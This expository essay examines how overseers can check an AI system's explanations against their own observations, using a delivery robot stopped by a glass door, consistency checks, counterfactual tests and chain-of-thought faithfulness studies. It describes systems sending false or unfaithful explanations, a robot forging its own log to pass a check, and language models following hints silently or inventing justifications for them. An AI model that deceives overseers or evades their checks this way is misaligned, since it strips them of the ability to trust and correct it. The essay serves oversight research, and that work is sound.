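# Checking an AI system's explanations against what its overseer can observe

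## What the system sees, what the overseer sees, and what an explanation claims

When an AI system explains why it took an action, its overseer must accept the explanation, question it or correct the system. One way to decide is to compare the explanation with what the overseer can observe. This is difficult when the system acted on sensor readings, files or inferences that the overseer does not have. Engineers face this problem in robotics and in explainable AI, the field that tries to make automated decisions understandable. Alignment researchers study a version of it called "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting a system to report what it knows about facts hidden from the people asking.

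### The robot in the corridor

A delivery robot drives down an office corridor, stops, and sends the message "A closed glass door is ahead." An employee supervises the robot remotely through a live camera feed and a battery gauge. The feed shows an open corridor because clear glass doesn't show up on it. The robot also has an ultrasonic range sensor, which times the echo of a sound pulse, but the employee doesn't receive its readings.

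Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *GlassGuard* that a camera pointed at a pane mostly captures the scene behind the glass or reflected in it. LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light, also fails often because the beam can pass through the glass, but sound bounces back. In *Sensor Data Fusion for a Mobile Robot Using Neural Networks*, Barreto-Cubero, Gómez-Espinosa and colleagues (2021) drove a small robot with a stereo camera, a LiDAR and two ultrasonic sensors among glass panels indoors. The ultrasonic sensors detected the glass that the camera and LiDAR missed. With LiDAR alone, the root-mean-square error in distance exceeded two metres; adding the ultrasonic readings cut it to two or three centimetres.

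The example simplifies by assuming that the overseer cannot spot the door on the feed. An overseer with better software, or a sharper eye for a door frame, might spot it. Vision models have become fairly good at finding glass in an image, and the mapping system that Guo and colleagues built starts from such a model.

### Observations, latent variables and channels

The employee is the overseer, the person who must accept, question or correct what the system did. Another AI model can also fill this role. An observation is anything a party receives directly, through its senses, a sensor feed or a record it can read. A latent variable is a fact about the situation that a party does not observe and can at most infer.

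In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) represent a situation as a graph whose arrows stand for causal influence or, when they point into a decision, for information. A variable is observable for a party at the moment of a decision if an arrow runs directly from it to that decision; otherwise it is latent. The same fact can therefore be observable for the robot and latent for the employee.

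On this definition, the glass door is latent for both the robot and the overseer. The robot observes an echo, which gives a distance (say 1.2 metres) but not a material. It infers a closed glass door because something returns sound from a spot where the camera shows open floor, and perhaps because the building plan puts a door there. The echo reading is the robot's privileged information, meaning information that the system has and the overseer lacks. An overseer who doubts the robot's message can therefore doubt the reading, or accept the reading and doubt the inference that the echo comes from a door.

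A channel is one source of readings about a situation. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, a mathematical treatment of what an evaluator can establish, gives the idea an exact form. Write *s* for the actual situation and *o*ᵢ(*s*) for the reading that channel *i* gives in it. The channel cannot separate *s* from another situation *s′* if *o*ᵢ(*s*) = *o*ᵢ(*s′*). If this holds for every channel that an observer reads, the observer must reach the same conclusion in both situations, because a conclusion can depend on the situation only through the readings. Applied to the corridor:

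| Channel | Who receives it | Reading if a glass door is closed | Reading if the way is clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Robot and overseer | Open corridor | Open corridor |
| Battery gauge | Robot and overseer | Current charge | The same charge |
| Ultrasonic sensor | Robot | Echo from 1.2 metres | No echo within range |
| Robot's message | Overseer | Whatever the robot sends | Whatever the robot sends |

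The camera and the gauge give the same readings whether or not the door is there, so the overseer cannot use them to find out. The robot could report in its message whether the door is there, but the overseer could not use either instrument to check that report.

A record is a log of actions and results that a system writes as they happen rather than afterwards. A time-stamped file of echo times is a record, unlike the message about the door. According to *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, a 2026 paper on delegating work to AI agents, a retrievable record lets people depend less on the endorsements of intermediaries, provided that the record stays intact and someone can check its claims.

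### Where the gap comes from

In the corridor, the overseer lacks the data. The same thing happens without any hardware. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term "information gap" for an agent whose inputs include sources that its principal, the person it acts for, never sees. In its example, the agent acts on information from a vendor's web page that the principal would have rejected. The overseer can also lack data about the system itself. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) points out that a principal typically gets an explanation that the agent composes after the fact, and usually does not see the reasoning that came before it.

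Two accidents in Chicago show how little outside observers can tell about why a robot crashed. On 23 March 2026, a Serve Robotics delivery robot drove through the glass of a bus shelter, and a day later a Coco Robotics robot broke the glass of another shelter. Bystanders' video of the Serve crash shows the robot almost halfway past the shelter when it veers into the pane. When Popular Science's *Delivery robots keep crashing into bus shelters* appeared, neither company had explained what happened. The video is equally consistent with sensors that failed to detect the glass and with a steering fault in a robot whose sensors had detected it.

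A new instrument can supply missing data. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose existence astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. The planet stayed latent for all of them until September 1846, when Johann Galle saw it through a telescope and corrected its calculated position by one degree. In the corridor example, streaming the ultrasonic readings to the employee would similarly make at least the echo observable to them.

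But an overseer can have the data and be unable to interpret it. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams its camera feed and LiDAR points to a person, so that both have the same observables. The person can't interpret the point sets, so the drone's estimates of the size and distance of objects may be much better. The employee might have the same problem with a column of echo times. In Mahran's theory, telling two inputs apart is necessary for a task but not sufficient, which helps explain the problem. The employee may well notice that today's column of numbers differs from yesterday's and still not know which of them means a door. More data would not help this overseer, but a drawing of the echo on the camera image might.

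Sometimes the overseer also had access to the information and did not look. Suppose the supervision screen has a second tab that plots the ultrasonic readings, and the employee never opened it. The readings were available, so the robot held no privileged information about the echo, but an unread channel gives no protection. Mahran's mathematical results on what several channels can expose apply on the condition that the evaluator reads them all and checks them against one another.

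These situations look identical from outside because the employee cannot say whether the robot is right in any of them, but they call for different repairs and divide responsibility differently. A company that never transmitted the readings has little basis for blaming the employee for trusting the message. It has a stronger case if the employee could have opened the plot with one click, though someone busy supervising twenty robots might not have had time to check it.

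### The claim of fact and the claim of reason

When asked why it stopped, the robot answers that a closed glass door is ahead. It is making a claim of fact, that the door is there and closed, and a claim of reason, that it stopped because of the door. The robot states only the fact, but implies the reason by giving that fact in answer to a "why" question.

Evidence that a fact is true may not show that it was the reason for the system's action. The employee can walk to the corridor, touch the glass and confirm that the door exists, but the robot might still have stopped because its battery protection cut power to the motors. The door would have been there in either case, so confirming that it exists doesn't rule this out.

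Claims about reasons also differ in who can examine them. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* places stated reasons on a spectrum. A reason is legible if a third party can read it, contestable if it comes with a statement of what would overturn it, and verifiable if someone can check it against what the agent does. "A closed glass door is ahead" is legible. "I stopped because the range reading fell below 1.5 metres, and above that I would have driven on" is also contestable, because a test could show that the robot stops at longer ranges too. Whether it is verifiable depends on who is checking. An engineer could check it against the controller's log, but the employee, who has only a camera feed and a battery gauge, could not. The paper allows for this case, where a principal can read and challenge a reason that only someone else can verify.

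### Truthful, honest, faithful

People use these words loosely of AI systems, often as synonyms. They name different properties, and an explanation can have one without another.

A statement is truthful if it matches the facts. It is honest if it matches what the system itself takes to be most probable. Friedl and colleagues define both for an answer *y* to a question about a variable *Y*. The answer is truthful if *Y* = *y* in the actual environment. It is honest if, in the system's own model of the environment and given what the system observes,

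Pr(*Y* = *y* | observations) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *y′* | observations) for every possible value *y′*.

A causal model represents the system's beliefs, which leaves open whether the system has a mind. Under the definition, an honest answer is the system's best guess, even if the system is unsure. If the robot's model gives a probability of 0.5 to a closed glass door, 0.3 to a plastic barrier and 0.2 to a stray echo, the honest answer is "a closed glass door".

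An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that caused the action. Faithfulness is thus truth about the reason, and "truthful" on its own refers to the claim of fact. In explanations like the robot's, a door that the robot has not touched can affect the motors only through the robot's estimate that a door is there, so the explanation counts as faithful if that estimate caused the stop.

An explanation can be honest without being truthful if the robot is mistaken. The ultrasonic sensors that Barreto-Cubero and colleagues used return a single distance for a cone about 30 degrees wide and don't indicate where in the cone the obstacle is. Suppose the glass door is open and the echo comes from its metal edge, off to one side. The robot's model gives a closed door the highest probability, so the robot reports that the door is closed. The report is false but honest. It is also faithful,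 because the mistaken estimate is what stopped the robot.

The sensor also works better from some directions than others. Hopkins, Murali and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Glass Detection and Reprojection using Sensor Fusion Onboard Aerial Robots*, combined an ultrasonic sensor with a depth camera on a drone weighing under 300 grams and tested it on a pane with objects behind it. Recall, the share of true detections that the method made, was 79.6% on a head-on approach and 41.3% at an angle of five degrees. Switching off the ultrasonic filter lowered the head-on figure to 65.7% and left the angled figure unchanged. A reading that only the robot has can still be poor, so an overseer has no reason to defer to it merely because the robot alone has it.

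An explanation can also be true but dishonest. Suppose the ultrasonic sensor has failed and the robot's model rates a clear corridor most probable, but the robot sends the glass-door message because such messages have satisfied overseers before. If there happens to be a glass door, an employee who walks over to check will find the message confirmed.

In the battery case, the robot's explanation is truthful but not faithful. The door is there, and the robot has registered it and reports it correctly, but the battery protection had already cut the motors, so the explanation gives the wrong cause for the stop.

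An explanation from such a robot can be honest without being faithful. One component might stop the wheels while a language model writes the messages from the sensor readings and the fact that the robot has stopped, with no input from the motor controller. The language model names the door because that is the most probable reason given its inputs, but the actual cause was the battery protection. The explanation is therefore unfaithful, though still honest, because no part of the system has misreported its own best estimate. Friedl and colleagues limit their definition to questions about the value of a variable, so this use stretches it a little by treating "what caused the stop" as a variable with values such as door and battery.

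Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide when the system's observations are enough to settle the fact and the system is capable enough to use them. In the corridor with the stray echo, the observations do not settle the fact, so greater capability would not help. Friedl and colleagues also show that training on feedback about behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest system.

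### Understandable and accurate

An explanation must be correct and its recipient must understand it, and these two demands can conflict. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), published by the US standards institute NIST, treats them as separate principles. "Meaningful" requires the intended recipient to understand the explanation. "Explanation accuracy" requires the explanation to correctly reflect the reason for the output or the system's process, which is close to faithfulness as defined above. The other two principles require a system to supply evidence or reasons, and to operate only under the conditions it was designed for and with sufficient confidence.

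An explanation can meet one demand without meeting the other. If the robot sent the controller's raw state at the moment of the stop, it would describe the process accurately, but most employees would not understand it, much like the LiDAR points from the drone. "A closed glass door is ahead" is clear to everyone, but it is the wrong explanation if the battery caused the stop. Phillips and colleagues also distinguish explanation accuracy from decision accuracy, since a system can decide correctly and describe its process wrongly, or the reverse. For example, the robot was right to stop in front of a door even if it gave the wrong reason for stopping.

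They accept that a short explanation for a lay reader will leave things out, and they allow the measure of accuracy to vary with the audience. That seems reasonable for detail, but harder to accept for the inference from an echo to a door, which the short message leaves out entirely. "Something is 1.2 metres ahead that the camera does not show, probably a glass door" is a few words longer, but it lets the employee distinguish the reading from the guess.

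## Which false explanations a check against observation can catch

The employee in the corridor example cannot see the glass door, but can still compare the robot's message with the camera feed and the battery gauge. In a consistency check, the overseer asks whether any one situation could have produced all the available readings, counting the explanation as one of them. If none could, at least one reading is wrong, and an overseer who trusts the instruments will reject the explanation. Passing the check does not confirm the explanation, because other situations may fit the instruments equally well.

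Engineers have long looked for faults in this way. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, defined a diagnosis as a set of broken components that makes the description of a device consistent with what someone observed and includes no unnecessary components. One example is a full adder, a circuit of five logic gates that adds three binary digits. Given 1, 0 and 1, it should output a sum digit of 0 and a carry digit of 1, but the faulty circuit outputs the reverse. Three diagnoses fit: the first exclusive-or gate failed alone, the second exclusive-or gate failed together with the or gate, or the second exclusive-or gate failed together with one of the and gates. Measuring the first exclusive-or gate's output would narrow this down. The output should be 1, so a 0 would show that this gate had failed, while a 1 would leave the two double faults.

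### How channels combine

A channel groups together situations that it cannot distinguish. Several channels together separate two situations if any one of them does. Mahran calls this combined grouping the join of the channels and compares it to laying one ruled grid over another. Two points share a cell of the overlay only if they share a cell of every grid.

Suppose the robot stopped for one of four reasons: a person was in the way, the battery was low, a glass door was closed, or the planner (the software that works out the robot's route) had a fault. Assume for now that only one of these is true at a time and that the instruments are always accurate.

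| Cause of the stop | Camera | Battery gauge | Ultrasonic log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the way | Person | Normal | Echo |
| Low battery | Open corridor | Low | No echo |
| Closed glass door | Open corridor | Normal | Echo |
| Planner fault | Open corridor | Normal | No echo |

The employee starts with only the camera and the gauge. The camera separates the person from everything else, and the gauge does the same for the low battery. Together they separate every pair except the glass door and the planner fault.

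The robot could misreport each of the four causes as any of the other three, which makes twelve possible false explanations. With the camera alone, the employee can catch the six that invent a person or leave one out. With the gauge as well, which shows whether the battery is low, the employee can catch ten. The employee can't catch the robot reporting a planner fault as a glass door, or the reverse, with either one.

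### The redundancy bound

Mahran proves a general version of this result and calls it the redundancy bound. The system controls one channel, here its explanation, and can make that channel show any reading. Every other channel shows its true reading. The overseer reads all the channels and accepts the readings only if some situation would produce all of them.

Write *s* for the actual situation and *s′* for a false one. As before, *o*ᵢ(*s*) is the reading that channel *i* gives in *s*. Let *m*(*s*) be the message that correctly describes *s*. The system can then lead the overseer to accept *s′* in place of *s* if and only if

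*o*ᵢ(*s*) = *o*ᵢ(*s′*) for every channel *i* that the system does not control, and *m*(*s*) ≠ *m*(*s′*).

The condition on *m* only requires that the two situations call for different messages, since otherwise the message would not be false. A false explanation passes the check exactly when every channel outside the system's control gives the same reading in the situation described as in the true one.

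The proof has two directions. For the first, suppose the overseer accepts *s′*. An overseer who checks consistency accepts only a situation that would produce every reading received. The uncontrolled channels show their true readings, *o*ᵢ(*s*), so *o*ᵢ(*s′*) = *o*ᵢ(*s*) for every uncontrolled channel, and only the message can differ.

For the other direction, suppose that every uncontrolled channel gives the same reading in *s* and *s′*. In state *s*, the system sends *m*(*s′*). Each uncontrolled channel shows *o*ᵢ(*s*), which equals *o*ᵢ(*s′*), so the overseer has exactly the readings that *s′* would produce and accepts the message.

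The proof does not depend on why the explanation is false. A robot that lies about a door will pass or fail the check under the same conditions as a robot that has mistaken a stray echo for a door.

Anyone can derive the bound from the definition of a consistency check, so it does not depend on the authority of the paper, a single-author preprint from October 2026. The ideas behind it are also much older. As Mahran notes, logicians already study the join of several observers' groupings under the name "distributed knowledge". Economists study a related setting called partial verification, in which a person reports private information to a decision-maker but can make only some false reports. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021), which traces the setting to work by Green and Laffont in 1986, explains why the restriction is needed. If anyone could make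 any report, everyone would send the one that brought the best outcome, and the decision-maker would learn nothing. In the corridor, the instruments determine which false reports are possible.

The bound assumes an explanation specific enough to single out one situation. "Something was blocking the way" could mean a person or a glass door, so a check refutes it only if the instrument readings rule out both. If the real cause was a planner fault, the overseer can use the camera to refute "a person was in the way" but not the vaguer message, because the camera doesn't rule out a glass door. An overseer who receives a vague explanation should therefore ask what the obstacle was before checking anything.

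### Which extra channels help

To tell a glass door from a planner fault, the employee needs a record that would differ between the two. The ultrasonic log is such a record, provided that the employee can read it and the robot cannot alter it. If the robot blames a glass door for a planner fault, the log will lack the echo from 1.2 metres that a door should have produced.

The camera and the gauge remain necessary. The log alone would confuse a person with a glass door, since both return an echo, and a low battery with a planner fault. Any two of the three instruments leave one pair together:

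- camera and gauge: glass door and planner fault;
- camera and log: low battery and planner fault;
- gauge and log: person and glass door.

Telling all four causes apart requires all three instruments. Robot builders combine sensors on the same principle. Hopkins and colleagues describe earlier systems in which a depth camera finds a window frame and an ultrasonic sensor checks for a range reading inside it. Both are needed because the frame could surround an open window and the range reading could come from something else nearby.

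Under Mahran's join criterion, a new channel increases what the channels separate together if and only if it separates some pair that no existing channel separates. This follows from the definition of the join, which separates exactly the pairs that at least one channel separates. For example, a second camera mounted beside the first and facing the same way shows an open corridor both when there is a glass door and when the planner has failed, so it adds nothing, however sharp its picture. Mahran points to the same rule in software testing, where a method from 1993 drops a test if the remaining tests already cover every requirement it covers.

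Viewing a scene from a second position may reveal an error that can't be seen from the first. The mapping system that Guo and colleagues built estimates where a pane of glass stands in three dimensions. If it puts the pane at the wrong depth, the estimated pane can still line up with the glass in the original image. Once the robot moves, the estimated pane no longer lines up with the glass in the new images, and the system removes it from the map.

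This check works only if the robot cannot alter the log. If the robot's software can rewrite the file, the robot controls both the message and the log, and the same proof applies to the two together. The robot can then send the message about the door along with an invented echo. Asking the robot more questions has the same weakness. If the employee asks how far away the door is, the robot can answer "1.2 metres", and the employee has no independent way to check. Mahran concludes that an overseer gains more from a channel the system cannot influence than from closer analysis of one it controls. Such a channel could be a log the system cannot write to, or a probe of its internal state, to the extent that the system cannot shape what the probe reads.

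A robot can also influence a channel without writing to it. If it turns towards the corridor wall, its ultrasonic sensor will record a real echo, and the untouched log will seem to support the message about the door. But the camera feed would also show the turn, which might expose the false explanation. The bound holds exactly only if the uncontrolled channels stay undisturbed. Mahran notes that a disturbance can let more false explanations through or reveal some that would have passed.

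### Noisy instruments

A camera that sometimes misses people cannot strictly contradict the explanation "a person stepped in front". An empty picture is consistent with it, yet still counts against it. Bayes' rule gives the amount. For an explanation *H* and a reading *e*,

Pr(*H* | *e*) = Pr(*e* | *H*) Pr(*H*) / [Pr(*e* | *H*) Pr(*H*) + Pr(*e* | not *H*) Pr(not *H*)].

Suppose the robot reports that a person stepped in front, and its past record leads the employee to give this a credence of 0.8. The camera shows a person 90% of the time when one is there and 5% of the time when nobody is. The picture is empty, so the credence falls to

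(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.27 ≈ 0.30.

By the same figures, 80 of every 100 such messages are true and 20 are false. On average, 8 of the true messages and 19 of the false ones come with an empty picture. An employee who rejected every message with an empty picture would catch nearly all the false ones but also reject 8 true ones. Engineers who monitor machines have the same problem. *An Integrated Framework for Diagnosis and Prognosis of Hybrid Systems* (2013) describes tests that compute residuals, the differences between sensor readings and a model's predictions. A residual should be zero when the readings fit the model, but noise can make it non-zero and raise a false alarm.

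The empty picture would barely change the employee's credence in "a glass door is ahead". Suppose the robot had sent that message instead, and the employee's credences were 0.80 for a glass door, 0.15 for a planner fault, 0.03 for a low battery and 0.02 for a person. The picture would raise the credence in a glass door to 0.81, only because it makes a person even less likely. The ratio of the credence in a glass door to the credence in a planner fault would stay at 16 to 3.

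Bayes' rule in its odds form explains why that ratio does not move:

Pr(door | *e*) / Pr(fault | *e*) = [Pr(door) / Pr(fault)] × [Pr(*e* | door) / Pr(*e* | fault)].

If the camera produces each possible picture with the same probability in both situations, the last fraction equals 1, and even a thousand pictures will not change the odds. This is a counterpart of the redundancy bound for noisy observations. Mahran's own results assume exact perception, and the paper leaves open how well they extend to perception that comes in degrees.

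The ultrasonic log does shift the odds, but how much depends on where the robot stands. As a rough illustration based on Hopkins and colleagues' drone tests, suppose a glass door returns an echo with probability 0.8 head-on and 0.4 at an angle of five degrees. Suppose also that the probability of a stray echo with no door is 0.05, and that we initially give the door a probability of 0.8 and a planner fault 0.2.

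| Log | Credence in the door, head-on | Credence in the door, at an angle |
|---|---|---|
| Echo | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| No echo | 0.46 | 0.72 |

An echo is strong evidence of a door from either position because stray echoes are rare. A missing echo is much weaker evidence that there is no door when the robot is at an angle, because a door often returns no echo then. An employee who knew that the log was empty but not how the robot was facing could easily overestimate the evidence against a door.

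Experiments with flying robots also suggest that ultrasound is useful but imperfect. Velmurugan, Brush and colleagues (2026), in *MilliWatt Ultrasound for Navigation in Visually Degraded Environments on Palm-Sized Aerial Robots*, flew a small drone among transparent plastic walls less than 0.02 millimetres thick. The drone used only ultrasound to avoid obstacles and completed 17 of 22 flights without a collision. This is not a detection rate, because the result also depends on how well the drone steered. *Active Contact Engagement for Aerial Navigation in Unknown Environments with Glass* (2025) notes that uncertainty about an echo's direction often limits ultrasonic sensors, which then need a depth camera or laser scanner as well. In its own approach, the robot also touches the suspected glass.

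Noise also slightly changes the conclusion about the second camera. The message about a person had an initial credence of 0.8. If two cameras miss people independently, two empty pictures lower that credence to about 0.04. If both miss the same people, perhaps because a pillar hides them, the second picture adds nothing and the credence stays at 0.30, where the first picture left it. Cameras mounted side by side will share most of their blind spots, though a second one could still help with random flaws in the picture. Mahran makes a similar point about AI models that judge other models' answers. Sampling one judge repeatedly adds no new distinctions, so any benefit comes from averaging its votes.

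### Assumptions behind the check

The calculation with two cameras multiplies their error rates, which is valid only if they fail independently. Sensors on the same robot often share a power supply and a data link. A voltage dip could freeze the camera on an old picture of an open corridor and disable the ultrasonic sensor. If a person then stepped out and the robot stopped on touching them, the instruments would all point to a planner fault, and all but the gauge would be misleading.

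*A Probabilistic Model For Sensor Validation* (2013) makes a related assumption in part of its derivation, that two errors will not cancel each other out. Its method checks for sensors whose readings don't fit those of related sensors. One broken sensor makes the related ones look faulty too, so the method uses the pattern of apparent faults to identify the real one. If two errors did cancel out, the readings would fit together and the method would detect no fault.

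The overseer also has to know what each channel would show in each situation. An employee who wrongly believes that glass is visible on the camera will see an open corridor and reject a true message about a glass door. The redundancy bound doesn't protect against this mistake, because it assumes that the overseer has the whole table right. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) proves that success in identifying faults in robots' perception depends both on how much redundancy a system has and on how well the tests capture it.

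The list of causes is also probably incomplete. If a wheel jammed, the camera would show an open corridor, the battery would read normal and there would be no echo, just as with a planner fault. An employee who had ruled out the person, the battery and the door might then wrongly blame the planner. It would be safer to conclude that none of the instruments shows the cause.

Mahran's theory also assumes that a system keeps no memory between inputs, so the same input always gets the same reply. Real robots do keep memory, and an overseer can also learn from the order of events. In *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes on monitoring systems while they run, Bollig (2026) describes an observer who compares whole histories. The observer knows that an error has occurred only if it occurs in every possible history that fits the observations so far.

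Bollig compares four simple systems in which an observer cannot see the error directly. In the first, the signal is always the same whether or not the error occurs, so the observer can never detect it. In the second, the signal always changes two steps after the error, which lets the observer detect it. In the third, the signal also changes after the error, but with no limit on the delay, so the observer will eventually detect the error but can't say how long that will take. In the fourth, the usual signal disappears only for the step at which the error occurs. After that, the observer can tell that the error occurred only by remembering the gap.

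Observations over time can help the employee in the same way. A single camera frame cannot distinguish a glass door from a clear corridor. But if the footage shows a cleaner walking straight through the spot just after the robot stopped, without reaching for a handle, a closed door becomes hard to believe. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* also proves that combining identical sets of tests over time can improve the identification of faults and never makes it worse. The glass map that Guo and colleagues built uses accumulated evidence too. Real glass often reaches the ground, so one glimpse of walkable floor is not enough to rule out a pane. The system keeps competing counts of evidence for glass and for floor, and deletes a pane where the evidence for floor is clearly stronger.

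Unreliable sensors make this reasoning about histories harder. In *A Uniform Framework for Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems with Unreliable Sensors* (2022), the observer must consider what the sensors might have reported as well as what might have happened. The observer can be certain of a fault only when every combination of events and sensor reports that matches the observations contains it. The redundancy bound also holds for histories, because the proof stays the same if *s* stands for everything that happened during the shift and each *o*ᵢ(*s*) for a complete recording.

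Dropping the assumption that only one cause holds at a time weakens the check more. If a planner fault stops the robot in front of a closed glass door, all three instruments give the same readings as if the door had caused the stop. The robot's message about the door passes the check because the instruments record the corridor and the battery but not what the planner did.

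## Whether a true observation was the real reason for the action

Confirming that the glass door is there does not show that the robot stopped because of it. The employee also needs to know what the robot would have done without the door, and better sensors pointed at the corridor would not show that.

### The counterfactual test

The usual way to test whether a cited factor caused an action is to remove the factor and see whether the action changes. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to objects in street scenes. It calls an object "active" if removing it from the last two seconds would change the car's speed, acceleration or heading. In one example, a car drives on under a green light, with a pedestrian by the crosswalk and a vehicle parked on the shoulder. The light is active. The pedestrian is "dormant", because they would affect the car if they stepped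 into the road, and the parked vehicle is a "distractor". An explanation that cited the parked vehicle would be wrong about why the car drove on, even though the vehicle was there.

An engineer could test the robot's explanation like this:

1. Note the robot's starting point, route, battery charge and software version, and confirm that it stops again when nothing has changed.
2. Open the glass door, which is the factor that the explanation cites.
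3. Keep everything else as it was.
4. Run the robot again, several times if its behaviour varies.
5. Compare the runs. If the robot now drives through, the door made the difference. If it stops in the same place, it didn't need the door to stop.

Let *a*(*x*, *u*) be the action when the cited factor has the value *x* and everything else is *u*. The factor made a difference if *a*(present, *u*) ≠ *a*(absent, *u*). If behaviour varies between runs under the same conditions, the engineer can compare how often the action occurs with and without the factor. A robot that stops in nine of ten runs with the door closed and one of ten with it open is clearly responding to the door. A more specific explanation allows a finer test. If the explanation is that the robot stops whenever the range reading falls below 1.5 metres, the engineer can place obstacles at different distances and see which ones make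 it stop.

### Where the test misleads

The test can fail if two causes were each enough to produce the action. For example, the door may be closed while the planner also has a fault that would halt the robot anyway.

| Glass door | Planner | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Faulty | Stops |
| Open | Faulty | Stops |
| Closed | Working | Stops |
| Open | Working | Drives on |

Only the last row, where both factors change, shows that they matter. If the engineer starts from the first row and changes either factor alone, the robot still stops, so neither factor seems to matter. Each extra factor doubles the number of runs needed to test every combination, so ten suspected causes would need 1,024 runs.

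One cause can also act before another that would have had the same effect. In the battery case, the protection circuit cut the motors before the robot could stop for the door. If the engineer recharges the battery and reruns the robot, it will stop for the door instead, which makes the battery look irrelevant. The exact stopping point may reveal the error, since the recharged robot might roll half a metre further. The engineer should therefore record the action in detail, not just that the robot stopped.

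Changing an input may introduce something unusual that the system reacts to. Opening the door could leave its metal edge within range of the ultrasonic sensor, and the robot would stop for the edge. Edited images carry a similar risk. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) erased objects from camera footage to test driving models. They first had five people rate three erasing methods, and chose the one that averaged 4.61 out of 5. They then discarded footage with visible traces of the edit, such as the red glare of an erased car's tail lights, which a model might have reacted to.

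Sometimes nobody can run the test. The Serve robot that drove into a Chicago bus shelter broke the pane, and that exact moment can't be restaged. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes asking what would happen if a traffic light turned red from asking whether a car that drove on would have done so if the light had been red. An experiment can answer only the first question, because the second concerns one past event. Chembu and colleagues note that driving data never show what would have happened otherwise. They computed 1,000 alternative paths, which they treat as plausible references, not measurements. Even judging which objects mattered in a recording proved difficult. Human reviewers had to correct 46% of the 3,189 causal graphs that an AI model had drafted.

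A company that saved every sensor input and the exact software could replay the crash in simulation with the pane removed. Without these records, the company could only test the same model of robot at similar shelters. That would show how such robots tend to behave, which is weaker evidence about why this one veered.

### Planting the cause

Language models are easier to test because researchers can easily rerun them and choose the cause themselves. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer, mentions the hint. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) lists typical hints, such as a statement that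 a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C, or a snippet of grading code that accepts only C.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) established this approach. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) applied it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) summarises the findings: hints changed answers without appearing in the explanations, and reasoning models frequently left out hints they had used.

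Dhoot and colleagues tested eleven newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They gave each model 60 graduate-level science questions that it had answered correctly at least half the time without a hint, so that it had less reason to rely on one. The simple hint gave a wrong answer in a tag beside the question. They measured how often a model chose the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint, and subtracted how often it chose that answer when there was no hint. The result ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5.

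Other hints hid the answer in a small calculation. In one, the model had to number the letters from A = 0, add X and D, and take the remainder after dividing by 4. The sum is 23 + 3 = 26, which leaves remainder 2, or option C. With these hints, GPT-5.5's figure fell from 38 points to 5, and most models came close to zero. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints but almost always showed the calculation.

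Emmons and colleagues had found the same pattern in Google's Gemini models in 2025. Their explanation is that if a model cannot do a calculation without writing it down, it has to leave a trace when it uses the result. This is encouraging for anyone who monitors difficult tasks, but the experiment's results could also mean that a model is less willing to follow a hint once it has to work it out openly. Dhoot and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

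In one study, models often disclosed hints they could have used silently. Across five kinds of puzzle, they followed a hint without mentioning it at most 30% of the time, even when they could solve the puzzle without written reasoning. Disclosure seems to be a habit rather than a necessity, and further training could weaken it. After an early training stage, OLMo-3 openly described the conflict between its own answer and the hint. After the next stage, it followed hints less often but more often constructed a justification that made the hinted answer look like its own conclusion.

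The corridor robot can stop for a low battery without writing out a calculation, so its message can omit that reason. The finding about complex hints is therefore little reassurance to the robot's overseer.

### Influences that arrive through tools

In most of these experiments, the hint is in the user's message, where an overseer can read it. But an AI agent also picks up information from emails, files and web pages that the overseer may never open. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the location of the information matters. It gave 15 open-weight models questions on contested topics, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with evidence of the user's political or ethical leanings. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a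 tool call.

They looked for more than a mention. A chain of thought can note that the user is conservative and then argue for the conservative side without ever stating that it is tailoring the answer. Gema and colleagues counted only an explicit statement of that decision. If *F* is the share of answers that follow the user's leaning and *V* is the share of those whose reasoning states the decision, then

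unstated following = *F* × (1 − *V*).

With *F* = 0.5 and *V* = 0.6, for example, a fifth of all answers would follow the user's leaning without saying so.

All 15 models followed the leaning without saying so more often when the information came through a tool, by between 3 and 21 percentage points. Models also stated the decision less often when they had to infer the leaning from raw material, such as a browsing history, than when a summary spelled it out. The information may not have changed every answer the study counted, since a model might have taken the same side anyway. To limit this, the researchers kept only cases where the model had not taken a firm position without the information.

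Asking models to attribute each piece of information to its source, and to state how it shaped the answer, helped only some of them. The instruction narrowed the gap in unstated following between tools and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because unstated following became more common for user messages, so the narrower gap doesn't show that their explanations improved.

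### Monitoring GPT-6 Astra

Newer models are not necessarily easier to monitor. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) for the model reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests. In some, evaluators introduce a change, such as a hint, and a second model judges from the chain of thought whether the change influenced the answer.

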